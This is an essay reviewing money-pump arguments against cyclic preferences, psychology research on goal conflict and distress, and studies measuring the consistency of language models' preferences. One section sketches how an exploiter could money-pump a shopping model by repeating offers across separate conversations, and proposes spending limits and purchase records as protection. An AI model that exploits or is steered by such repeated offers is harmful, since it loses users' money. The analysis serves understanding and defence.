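Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could be resolute, adopting a plan and keeping to it even when she would later prefer to do something else. A resolute lawyer decides at the outset to refuse all three offers, and when the third comes, she refuses C because that was her plan.

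Gustafsson rejects this. He relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still bring about. If a colleague with the lawyer's preferences held A and received a single offer to exchange it for C, she should obviously accept. By the third offer, the lawyer has the same two outcomes open to her and differs from the colleague only in her history, so by this principle she should accept too.

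A defender of resolute choice can say that the history matters, because the lawyer made her plan for a good reason and her colleague made no plan. It would be strange to have a capacity for planning and drop every plan as soon as it became inconvenient. But if making the plan changes the lawyer's preferences, so that by the third offer she would rather keep A, her preferences are no longer cyclic when she has to choose. If it doesn't change them, she is refusing the job she prefers, and we still need to explain why that is rational.

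### Guarding against self-defeat

Chrisoula Andreou gives such an account in *Choosing Well* (2023). She agrees that rational agents don't knowingly defeat themselves, but denies that they must put their preferences in order to avoid doing so. They may instead have to choose an option they don't prefer.

Her main example, from Warren Quinn, is a man attached to a device that causes pain. He can turn it up one setting at a time, and with each step he gets more money. The extra pain is so slight that he always prefers the next setting to the one he is on. But he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, with a fortune and constant agony, so his preferences form a very long cycle.

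As Thoma explains it, Andreou's solution uses a second kind of judgement. Besides preferring one setting to another, the man can judge some settings good, or even great, and others terrible. The boundary between these categories is vague, so no single step takes him from a setting that is definitely good to one that is definitely worse than good, and the judgements don't help him if he considers one step at a time. Andreou concludes that rationality applies to the whole series of choices and requires him not to finish in a lower category than he could have, so at some point he has to stop, even though he would prefer to take one more step.

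Categories don't rule out the lawyer's loss, because she may think all three jobs good whether or not she loses 1. For such cases Andreou adds the principle that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse than another available option in one respect and otherwise the same. The job at the big firm minus 1 differs from the job at the big firm only in leaving her with less money, so it would be irrational for her to end up with it.

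Thoma thinks Andreou has given up on preferences too early. If rationality can assess a whole series of choices, a rule that mentions nothing except preferences will also block the pump. The rule comes from work on tournaments, where A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Write $Y \succ X$ for "she prefers Y to X". Then option $Y$ *covers* option $X$ when

$$Y \succ X \quad \text{and, for every other option } Z, \quad X \succ Z \rightarrow Y \succ Z$$

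Y covers X if the lawyer prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything she prefers X to. Under the rule, she must not end up with a covered option. The table applies the rule to the four places where she might finish.

| Outcome | What she prefers it to | Which outcome covers it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A minus 1 | None |
| B | C | None |
| C | A, A minus 1 | None |
| A minus 1 | B | A |

The lawyer may end up with any of the three jobs but not with A minus 1. Some earlier rules do not exclude A minus 1. Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972 that an agent may choose anything in the smallest group of options that nothing outside the group beats. The lawyer prefers A to A minus 1, A minus 1 to B, B to C, and C to A, so all four outcomes form a single cycle, and Schwartz's rule permits all of them.

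The covering rule lets her keep her cyclic preferences, with modest drawbacks. Wherever she stops, she will prefer some other job, but that is unavoidable when preferences go round in a circle. Both Andreou's requirement and Thoma's rule concern results that the agent could foresee, so a recruiter who makes each offer as a surprise might still get his fee. Both also conflict with decision-tree separability, because they tell the lawyer to turn down an exchange that her colleague should accept. Many decision theorists hold that all requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment, and for them the pump still counts against cyclic preferences. Anyone who thinks that a person can be rational or irrational over a stretch of time can use these rules to answer it.

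### By whose standard does she lose?

More basically, the lawyer may have no reason to think of the result as a loss overall. Katja Grace, who works on the risks of advanced AI, has asked whether an incoherent agent has more reason, by its own standards, to become coherent than to become less so. After one lap the lawyer has lost 3, which she minds. But she has also made three moves she considered improvements, each worth more to her than its price. It isn't clear why she should become coherent because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

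Grace supports this with an example about indifference. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and \$1, and also between an apple and \$2. Then she is implicitly indifferent between \$1 and \$2, since she can trade either for the apple and the apple for the other. If this holds however much money she has, she can go from any sum to any other by repeating these trades, without ever making one she minds. A loaf of bread worth \$2 to her is worth one apple if she values apples at \$2, and two if she values them at \$1. She can then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace adds that this picture must be missing something, because slightly incoherent people don't seem indifferent to everything and seem to grow more coherent over time. She also allows that incoherence might stay within one region of a person's preferences.

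One reply is that the lawyer's preference for more money is safer than the others. However she sorts out her views about the three jobs, she will have to give up at least one of the preferences in the cycle, but she will still prefer A to A minus 1. That is therefore the preference to use if she wants to judge the result without first deciding which of her preferences is mistaken.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, replies more fully that defenders of the money pump use two standards without noticing. When they assume that the lawyer will make each swap, they judge rational choice by her preferences among whole outcomes. When they conclude that she has harmed herself, they rely on her more basic desires for particular things, such as interesting work, money and free evenings. By that second standard she is clearly worse off, since she has the same work and evenings as before and less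 money, but it was never clear that the same standard required her to make every swap.

In her later paper, Thoma gives several reasons for treating basic desires as the standard. People usually reach a preference near the end of deliberation, after considering what counts for and against each option, and they can make mistakes on the way. Someone could even prefer A minus 1 to A. If preferences were the only standard, that person would be required to throw money away. Thoma thinks these reasons also seem to undermine Andreou's appeal to categories such as "good" and "terrible".

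This partly answers Grace's question. An agent whose preferences among jobs are circular, but whose desires for money and free time are not, can use those desires to judge whether to change. She could not do so if those desires were incoherent too. Most people with circular preferences still have coherent desires like these, which may be why they stop after going around the circle once.

#### Who needs stable preferences?

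Even if the lawyer has reason to avoid the pump, she doesn't yet have reason to get rid of her cycle. Thoma points out that she could act against her preferences at the crucial moment, or change them while she deals with the recruiter. If her basic desires permit several rankings of the jobs, neither would be irrational.

Thoma finds one kind of agent who can't use these escapes. She suggests thinking of preferences as dispositions to choose, and imagining someone who wants her dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. Such a person would frustrate that desire if she took C over A on Monday but refused the same exchange on Tuesday because a recruiter had two more contracts in his bag. She does best to have preferences without cycles and act on them in every situation. For everyone else, Thoma concludes, instrumental rationality (taking the best means to one's ends) is more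 permissive than standard decision theory.

Stability is useful for many purposes. If the lawyer has a partner who needs to know which city they will live in, or clients who rely on her advice, it helps if her choices don't depend on the order in which she gets offers. But then the reason to avoid cycles comes from those purposes and is only as strong as they are. The reason may also be someone else's, as when an employer wants predictable decisions from an employee who doesn't care about being predictable.

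### Gaps are cheaper than cycles

A lawyer who can't rank the two firms can also trade her way from the big firm's improved offer, through the small firm's, down to the big firm's original offer, but her preferences only permit these trades and don't require them. The lawyer with a cycle prefers what she gets at every step, so she must make each trade if she acts on her preferences. Gustafsson calls the pump that works on a cycle forcing and the one that works on a gap non-forcing. If the lawyer with the gap tossed a coin at each unranked exchange, she would make both trades a quarter of the time. If she kept what she had whenever she had no preference, she would never make either.

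Gustafsson thinks a non-forcing pump is enough, because rationality shouldn't permit a series of choices that leaves someone with less than she could have had. The policy that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from Thornley and Petersen meets that demand, since an agent who follows it never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. Gustafsson again objects that the policy violates separability. Suppose two people hold the small firm's contract and can exchange it for the big firm's original offer. Under the policy, one of them may be allowed to accept while the other can't, because she once turned down something better than that offer.

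This seems a small oddity. Under the policy, she has to remember what she gave up, which people do anyway, and she never has to choose an option she likes less than another that is still open. The cyclic lawyer can escape the pump only by choosing such an option. So the money pump is a much weaker argument for completing one's preferences than for removing a cycle from them.

### Pumping a language model

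The pump works poorly on people because they notice it after one cycle of trades, but language models may not notice. A model that receives each offer in a separate conversation, with no record of the earlier ones, can't tell that it is back where it began. It also can't use any of the replies above, because an agent has to see the offers as a series to look ahead, keep to a plan or avoid a covered outcome. An exploiter could automate the offers and repeat them thousands of times.

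He might need only two options rather than a cycle of three. If a model chooses A over B when the question has one wording, and B over A when it has another, he can charge it for a swap in each direction. Random variation in the model's choices would slow him down but needn't stop him. Suppose a model makes each swap in a three-step cycle with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. It completes the cycle without refusing about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.343$), and when it refuses, he can ask again.

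Whether anyone loses money depends on what the model controls. A model that only answers a questionnaire has none to lose, but a model that buys things for a user can lose the user's money. That gives the user a financial reason to want the model's choices to be consistent, whether or not the model has preferences of its own. She could also protect herself with a spending limit, or with a record of purchases that flags any exchange that would return her to something she already had, at a loss. This would be a version of Andreou's solution, since it guards against the loss without changing the preferences.

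### Conflict and distress

Most people with conflicting aims never meet anyone who tries to exploit them, but they may still find the conflict stressful. Psychologists usually study this by asking people to list their personal goals, typically 10 to 15, and say how much pursuing one interferes with another. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) reviews thirty years of this research and distinguishes two sources of conflict. In resource conflicts, the goals compete for time, money or energy, as the lawyer's do. In inherent conflicts, the goals themselves or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. The paper's example is a manager who tries to be friends with his staff while also evaluating their performance.

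*Conflict among personal strivings* (Emmons and King, 1988) is the classic work. In two studies, 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they typically strove for, then rated how much these conflicted and how ambivalent they were about each one. One conflicting pair was keeping relationships on an equal footing and dominating other people. The students also kept diaries and reported their moods and physical symptoms. Those with more conflict and ambivalence reported more negative moods, depression and psychosomatic complaints, and scored higher on neuroticism. Conflict was also associated with more illness and visits to the health centre over the past year.

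A year later, the students' ratings of conflict and ambivalence had changed little, and the ratings predicted psychosomatic complaints over time. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that conflict came first. If a student's complaints are as stable as her conflicts, her conflicts this year will predict her complaints next year even if neither affects the other. Neuroticism could explain both, since an anxious student may see more conflict among her goals and notice more headaches.

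Emmons and King also provide the best-known evidence that conflict between goals can stall action. In a third study, they sampled undergraduates' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on strivings that involved conflict or ambivalence, and spent more time thinking about them. The lawyer who reads property listings near her daughter's school every night, but never asks for shorter hours, would fit this pattern. It is less clear that this is a cost overall. Someone who does little about two clashing goals may be getting on with the other thirteen, and it is often sensible to think about a hard choice before acting.

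Deciding doesn't always end the interference. Gorges and Grund describe research on people who have chosen one activity over another, such as students who stay in to work instead of going out. Just having the rejected option in mind can make the time less pleasant and the work worse, even if the person never switches to it.

#### Later results

Later studies have had less consistent results. In *Goal conflict and ambivalence interact to predict depression* (2011), Kelly, Mansell and Wood found that, among 120 students, those with *low* conflict between their goals and high ambivalence about them had the most symptoms of depression. Moberly and Dickson failed to replicate this with 210 undergraduates in *Goal conflict, ambivalence and psychological distress* (2018). In their sample, conflict and ambivalence were each associated with more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but the association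 for conflict did not depend on the level of ambivalence.

Moberly and Dickson also tested the students again after a month. Neither conflict nor ambivalence predicted whether symptoms had got worse. Among students with little ambivalence, anxiety fell more in those with more conflict. A month is short, so they could have missed a slow effect. But if conflict steadily wore people down, we would expect some sign of it.

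Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015) reviewed the field in *Goal conflict and well-being* and concluded that goal conflict impedes well-being, but the evidence was weakest for conflict between goals and stronger for ambivalence about a single goal. This doesn't contradict Marino's view that wanting a thing and its opposite is no worse than an ordinary conflict, since she was not making a claim about moods.

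Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure conflict. On a single scale from "these goals hinder each other" to "these goals help each other", two goals that do some of both get a middling score, as do two unrelated goals. Riediger and Freund (2008), in *Me against myself*, say that when researchers measure hindrance and help separately, the evidence clearly links conflict among higher-level goals to lower well-being. Moberly and Dickson measured them separately and found that hindrance was associated with symptoms but help was not. Their finding supports the association that Riediger and Freund describe, but not any worsening over time.

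Gorges and Grund cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal, which pools the results of many studies, alongside the evidence that conflict generally goes with lower well-being. They also cite it for a warning that the available study designs are hard to compare. If the studies measured different things under one name, we would learn little about any of them from their average.

#### How large is the effect?

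In *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) surveyed 846 Chinese college students, the largest sample here. The students thought of their five most important goals and rated statements about them, such as that pursuing some goals hurt their pursuit of others. They also rated their satisfaction with life and how much they had been feeling mixed emotions, positive and negative at once.

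The correlation between conflict and life satisfaction was −0.07, on a scale where −1 or 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in satisfaction that conflict accounted for, which was about half of one per cent. The correlation between conflict and mixed emotions was much larger, at 0.38.

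Sun and colleagues then estimated how much of the link with satisfaction ran through mixed emotions. An increase of one standard deviation in conflict (a standard measure of spread) went with an increase of 0.38 in mixed emotions, and an increase of one in mixed emotions went with a fall of 0.17 in satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

$$0.38 \times (-0.17) \approx -0.065$$

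The remaining direct effect of conflict on satisfaction was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that conflict lowers satisfaction only if it causes mixed emotions. That is a reasonable reading, but the students answered all the questions in one sitting of about ten minutes, so the same results could arise if unhappy students had more mixed emotions and therefore noticed more conflict among their goals.

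In Sun and colleagues' estimates, mixed emotions were associated with a larger fall in satisfaction among students who tended to describe actions abstractly (0.25) than among those who described them concretely (0.08, not statistically significant). This is the opposite of their suggestion that thinking in abstract terms reduces the harm. The abstract thinkers were more satisfied than the concrete thinkers when their emotions were not very mixed.

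A later paper, *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports on 788 Chinese students and again finds no significant direct path from conflict to life satisfaction. It may not be an independent replication. The two samples have almost the same average scores for conflict, mixed emotions and satisfaction, and an identical spread on all three, so they may include many of the same students.

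### Can anyone separate conflict from frustration?

Philosophers who think that conflict between aims is bad in itself have to find some harm beyond the frustrated aim. Psychologists have a similar problem in showing that conflict makes people unhappy, because people whose goals conflict usually fail at some of them and are often short of time or money. Either of these could make them unhappy even if the conflict itself did not.

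One theory suggests that conflict causes distress mainly through frustration. *The Take Control Course* (Morris, Mansell and McEvoy, 2016) describes a group therapy based on the idea that people constantly compare what they experience with what they want, and act to reduce the difference. It gives the example of a mother who wants her daughter to do normal things but also wants to keep her safe. Letting the girl go out makes her less safe, and keeping her in stops her from doing normal things. On this account, the mother feels bad for as long as there is a gap between what she wants and what she has, and conflict is harmful when it lasts because it keeps her from closing that gap. Morris and colleagues think that plenty of parents manage to balance the same two goals, and they do not regard that as a disorder.

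A researcher could measure how far people have got with each goal and adjust for it statistically, but the meaning of the adjusted result depends on what caused the frustration. If the mother is frustrated because her goals conflict, then adjusting for her frustration removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. If a shortage of money causes both her frustration and the conflict, then failing to adjust makes conflict look more harmful than it is. A researcher can't tell these two cases apart using a questionnaire given on a single day.

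It is also hard to separate conflict from its consequences. Gorges and Grund ask whether brooding over which goal to pursue is itself a conflict or a result of one. If a scale counted brooding as conflict, its scores would correlate with low mood partly because brooding is a common feature of low mood. Gorges and Grund also point out that people can have incompatible goals for years without being bothered, as long as they don't try to pursue both at once. A scale that counted only the conflicts people had noticed would leave out these cases and make conflict seem more unpleasant than it usually is.

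Experiments avoid some of these problems. Sun, Liu and colleagues cite laboratory and field experiments in which goal conflict reliably predicted mixed emotions, whether researchers had activated the conflict or it had arisen naturally. But reminding people that two of their goals conflict also reminds them that they will be disappointed about one.

A better experiment might copy the two versions of Ana's story, in which she gets her house on the coast but loses her novel, either because her publisher went bankrupt or because it only takes local authors. Participants could work towards two prizes. The rules would allow people in one group to win only one prize, while people in the other group could win both but would lose one in a draw. Everyone would go home with one prize, and the researchers would compare how the two groups felt along the way. A draw could also decide which prize people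 in the first group get, to spare them the strain of choosing, which the second group doesn't face.

This would come closer than questionnaires do, but the groups would still differ. People in the first group know from the start that they will lose a prize, while those in the second can hope until the draw. That hope might make the wait more pleasant and the loss more painful. Researchers could measure moods at both points, but to equalise the hope they would have to tell the second group that one prize was already gone, which would leave that group with only one prize to work for.

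The experiment would also measure only how people feel. If the first group felt worse, that would be a reason to help people avoid conflict. It would also be good evidence that conflict is instrumentally bad, but not good evidence that conflict is bad in itself.

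## How inconsistent are the preferences of language models?

A money pump can exploit a language model only if the model's choices are inconsistent. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the largest models have few inconsistencies of this kind. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. They used a program to repeatedly select the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs, and fitted one noisy utility function to each model's choices.

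Larger models answered more decisively and made choices that contained fewer cycles and that the utility functions fitted better. The largest models' preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles.

The trend with size is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes, and follows it in each comparison with probability $p$, independently of the others. It produces a cycle if it departs from the ranking only when comparing the top outcome with the bottom one, or if that is the only comparison where it follows the ranking. The probability of a cycle is therefore

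$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is 21% when $p$ is 0.7 and 9% when $p$ is 0.9. To get below 1%, the model has to follow its ranking about 99% of the time. Two models with equally orderly rankings can therefore have very different cycle rates, if one of them answers more steadily. The larger models may have better-organised preferences than the smaller ones, or just less noise.

### The ladder experiment

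As Isaacs complained, we may learn little from a utility function that fits a set of choices. Ajayi and colleagues therefore looked at whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They began with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and dropped those that can't vary by degree, such as legal rights that an AI either has or lacks. For each remaining outcome, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 identified the property that made it worth choosing and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions. They told it to vary quality rather than quantity, for example by turning a poor generator into an excellent one rather than adding more generators. Each outcome's seven versions form a ladder, with the original on the fourth step.

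A model might fail the test because a ladder was badly made, so the researchers used another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to check the ladders. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better of two versions at least 95% of the time and put all seven versions in the right order after they were shuffled. It also looked for steps that changed more than the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

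The researchers then compared every version with the same 30 statements from outside its ladder. At 20 trials per pair, half in each order, that comes to 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and each comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, one for each step. The win rates pass the monotonicity test if they never fall as the outcome improves:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

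Ajayi and colleagues give this example of a curve that fails:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The curve fails because the model chose the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth. It would pass if the value for the fifth version were 0.65. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

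The 16 model configurations scored 59.5% on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models had to choose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models contradict their own rankings, and that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

#### What counts as a failure

A failed curve doesn't have to contain a preference cycle. In the example, the model was close to evenly split over both the fourth and the fifth version. A clear cycle would require the model to usually choose the fourth version over the comparison statement, and the comparison statement over the fifth version. The score counts either kind of dip as one failure. With 20 trials, the smallest possible dip is 0.05, so a single different answer can make a whole curve fail.

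The researchers anticipated this objection and also measured how closely each curve resembled one that never falls. The fit averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and 77% of the curves had a statistically reliable upward trend. They think the remaining failures still matter because the models mostly answered decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, so a drop from near 1 to near 0 would be a real reversal.

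Some large dips could instead come from the order in which the options appear. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Ten repetitions of the same question will then mostly produce the same answer, so the 20 trials are closer to two observations, one for each order. Suppose a model chooses the fourth version in both orders, but picks whichever option comes first when it compares the fifth version with the same statement. Its win rate drops from 1 to 0.5. This inconsistency comes from the format of the question and may have nothing to do with the value of the outcomes.

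The test is also lenient in that a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning switched on, but only 58% of its curves had a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. A flat curve can be reasonable, because a sensible model will choose the ladder outcome every time if the comparison statement describes something much worse than anything on the ladder. But then improving the outcome can't change the choice, so the curve provides little evidence that the model's preferences carry over to new cases.

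#### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models that can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, with this feature on and off. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
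| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, and the smallest one most. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. Part of the improvement in the GPT-5.4 models may come from flatter curves. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell in all three, for example from 82% to 70% in Mini. If reasoning makes a model more decisive, more of its win rates will be exactly 0 or 1, and more of its curves will pass because they are flat.

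The scores don't rise steadily with size. Mini did better than the larger Standard model whether reasoning was on or off, and Nano with reasoning did better than Standard without it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two much smaller models, scored about the same as Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model more coherent. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

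These results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' finding than they may seem to. Three sizes of one model are weak evidence about a trend across 23 models, and the two tests measure different things. A model could have almost no cycles among 500 varied outcomes and still show small dips on half its ladders.

The lowest score in the experiment, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first phase of training. This is weak evidence that the later phases create coherence, because the researchers read this model's preferences directly from its probabilities instead of counting answers. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a difference in the third decimal place can make a curve fail, whereas the other models' win rates, which come from counted answers, often tie. This version also did better than most of the other models on the measure of fit.

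All these scores describe particular models at one time. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already have successors, which may do better or worse.

### One ranking or several?

A model whose choices contain cycles might have one ranking that it follows unreliably, or several rankings that it switches between. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) try to distinguish these possibilities in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters.

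Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The condition says that it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further above C than B is. In general, if $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, and both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, then

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

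If the model chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would fall short by 0.2. Some shortfalls will occur by chance in any finite sample. The researchers estimated how many by simulating a thousand data sets from a single noisy ranking fitted to each model's choices. They then compared the average shortfall in the simulated data with that in the real data.

The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They were still significantly larger when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so mixing different versions of the question doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

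#### A limit to the test

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, could produce such choices. This is too strong, because it assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' utility function, by contrast, gives each outcome its own variance.

For example, suppose jokes A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0. The scores for A and B vary little from one occasion to the next (standard deviation 0.5), but C's score varies a lot (standard deviation 5). By Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the model chooses A over B 92% of the time, B over C 58% of the time, and A over C 65% of the time. The condition requires the last figure to be at least 92%. So a model with a single ranking can violate the condition badly if some items are much harder to judge than others.

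Unequal noise of this kind can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, one option wins more than half the time only if its average score is higher, and average scores can't form a cycle. But the test adds such cycles and the milder shortfalls together, so we can't tell from a large total how many real cycles there were.

#### The mixture model

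Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may be inconsistent because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values, which would make it similar to the jury with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If a juror chosen at random answers each question, the jury picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, even though every juror is consistent.

In their statistical model, each ranking $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, which is the probability that it decides a given comparison. When it does, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

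$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$, and the fraction on the right is the formula that developers use for reward models. $\alpha_k$ is the probability that the choice is a coin toss. If $\alpha_k$ is 0.2 and $i$ leads by one point, the model chooses $i$ about 68% of the time.

To say how many rankings a model has, the researchers calculate an effective number from the weights:

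$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, but two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. The researchers allowed at most five rankings. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure converged poorly.

| Model | People to be hit | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
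| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

The estimates run from 1.00 to 4.89, nearly the whole range the researchers allowed. The highest ones need particular caution, because when the researchers tested the method on artificial data with a known number of rankings, it worked well for up to four rankings and less well for five.

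The human figure of 2.57 comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should hit. The largest group of human choices, 59%, fits a ranking that protects children and pregnant women. Another 26% fits one that protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the first. But the human data combine the answers of many people, so the human figure measures disagreement within a crowd, and one person might well have a single ranking. Surprisingly, some individual models seem to vary as much as the crowd.

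#### How well does the mixture explain the choices?

Adding rankings to a model always improves its fit to the data used to build it, so Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and tested how well each model predicted the choices in those pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations. The single-ranking models in this comparison did not give each item its own amount of noise, so they were a weaker test of the mixture than Mazeika and colleagues' utility function would have been.

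The number of rankings also doesn't track how inconsistent a model is. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture had only one ranking, although the first test had rejected a single ranking there too. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and GPT-OSS 20B had nearly four, but Gemma's excess shortfall was slightly larger (0.033 against 0.026). Something other than switching between rankings must be producing Gemma's inconsistency.

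The results for city populations are a more serious problem for the view that the rankings are value systems. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet OLMo 3 7B had almost five rankings for this task, twice as many as for the car dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, and distinguish it from the plural values they find in the moral task. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on knowing what the task is about, because the statistics look the same in both cases.

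### Gambles, budgets and long answers

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms that together guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, apply to any preferences, and the other two concern gambles.

The continuity axiom implies that if an agent prefers \$30 to \$20 and \$20 to \$10, some gamble between \$30 and \$10 is exactly as good as a certain \$20. The researchers varied the chance of winning the \$30 in steps of five percentage points and checked whether the model switched from the certain \$20 to the gamble only once. Under the independence axiom, mixing the same third option into two options shouldn't reverse the preference between them. So a model that prefers \$30 to \$20 should also prefer a 67% chance of \$30 to a 67% chance of \$20, if it gets \$10 otherwise in both cases.

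Models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, which agrees with most of the ladder results. But the tests of continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model can pass them by doing arithmetic, and reasoning unsurprisingly helps with that. The tests of completeness and transitivity didn't always include such an instruction, so they provide better evidence about the models' own preferences.

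Studies define even the simplest axiom, completeness, in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues treat it partly as decisiveness. Tak and colleagues require the same choice in both orders, and count an answer of "incomparable" as a violation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures completeness by how much probability a model gives to the answers on the menu, rather than to other words. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score on this index, fail Tak and colleagues' test, and appear indifferent on Mazeika and colleagues' measure. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that preferences may have gaps, "incomparable" is sometimes the best answer.

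*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews other tests of this kind. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, and its choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means that some utility function explains them all. People score lower in similar experiments. But a test with two goods and few budgets offers few opportunities for choices to contradict each other. A 2025 study found that models became much less consistent when the prompt assigned them a role, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

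Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency only within that role. An actor who plays a miser one day and a spendthrift the next isn't inconsistent about money. Tak and colleagues found that a small Qwen model told to pretend to be afraid almost never gambled, whatever the odds, and that one told to pretend to be angry said it was indifferent between \$20 and \$30. Pooling such answers with the model's ordinary ones would make its preferences look chaotic. Within each role, though, acting out an emotion only modestly reduced compliance with the axioms.

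#### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often use language models to compare other models' answers, and cycles in their judgments can make the resulting rankings unreliable. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three older models judge long answers to questions such as how or why something happens. GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama-4's in 12.2%, and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%.

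These rates are much higher than the rate of under 1% in Mazeika and colleagues' study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues exclude a set of three answers if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, for example because the same answer won both. This makes their rates higher. Their comparisons are also harder, because two competent answers to the same question are usually closer in quality than two random states of the world.

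A model can produce few cycles and still be a poor judge. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. GPT-4o produced cycles less than a third as often as Gemini-2.5, but agreed with human verdicts only slightly more often, 69% of the time against 68%. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases.

### Noise, several value systems, or no stable values

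These results could mean that a model has one ranking and follows it imperfectly, that it has several value systems, or that it has no stable values and responds to whatever cues each question contains.

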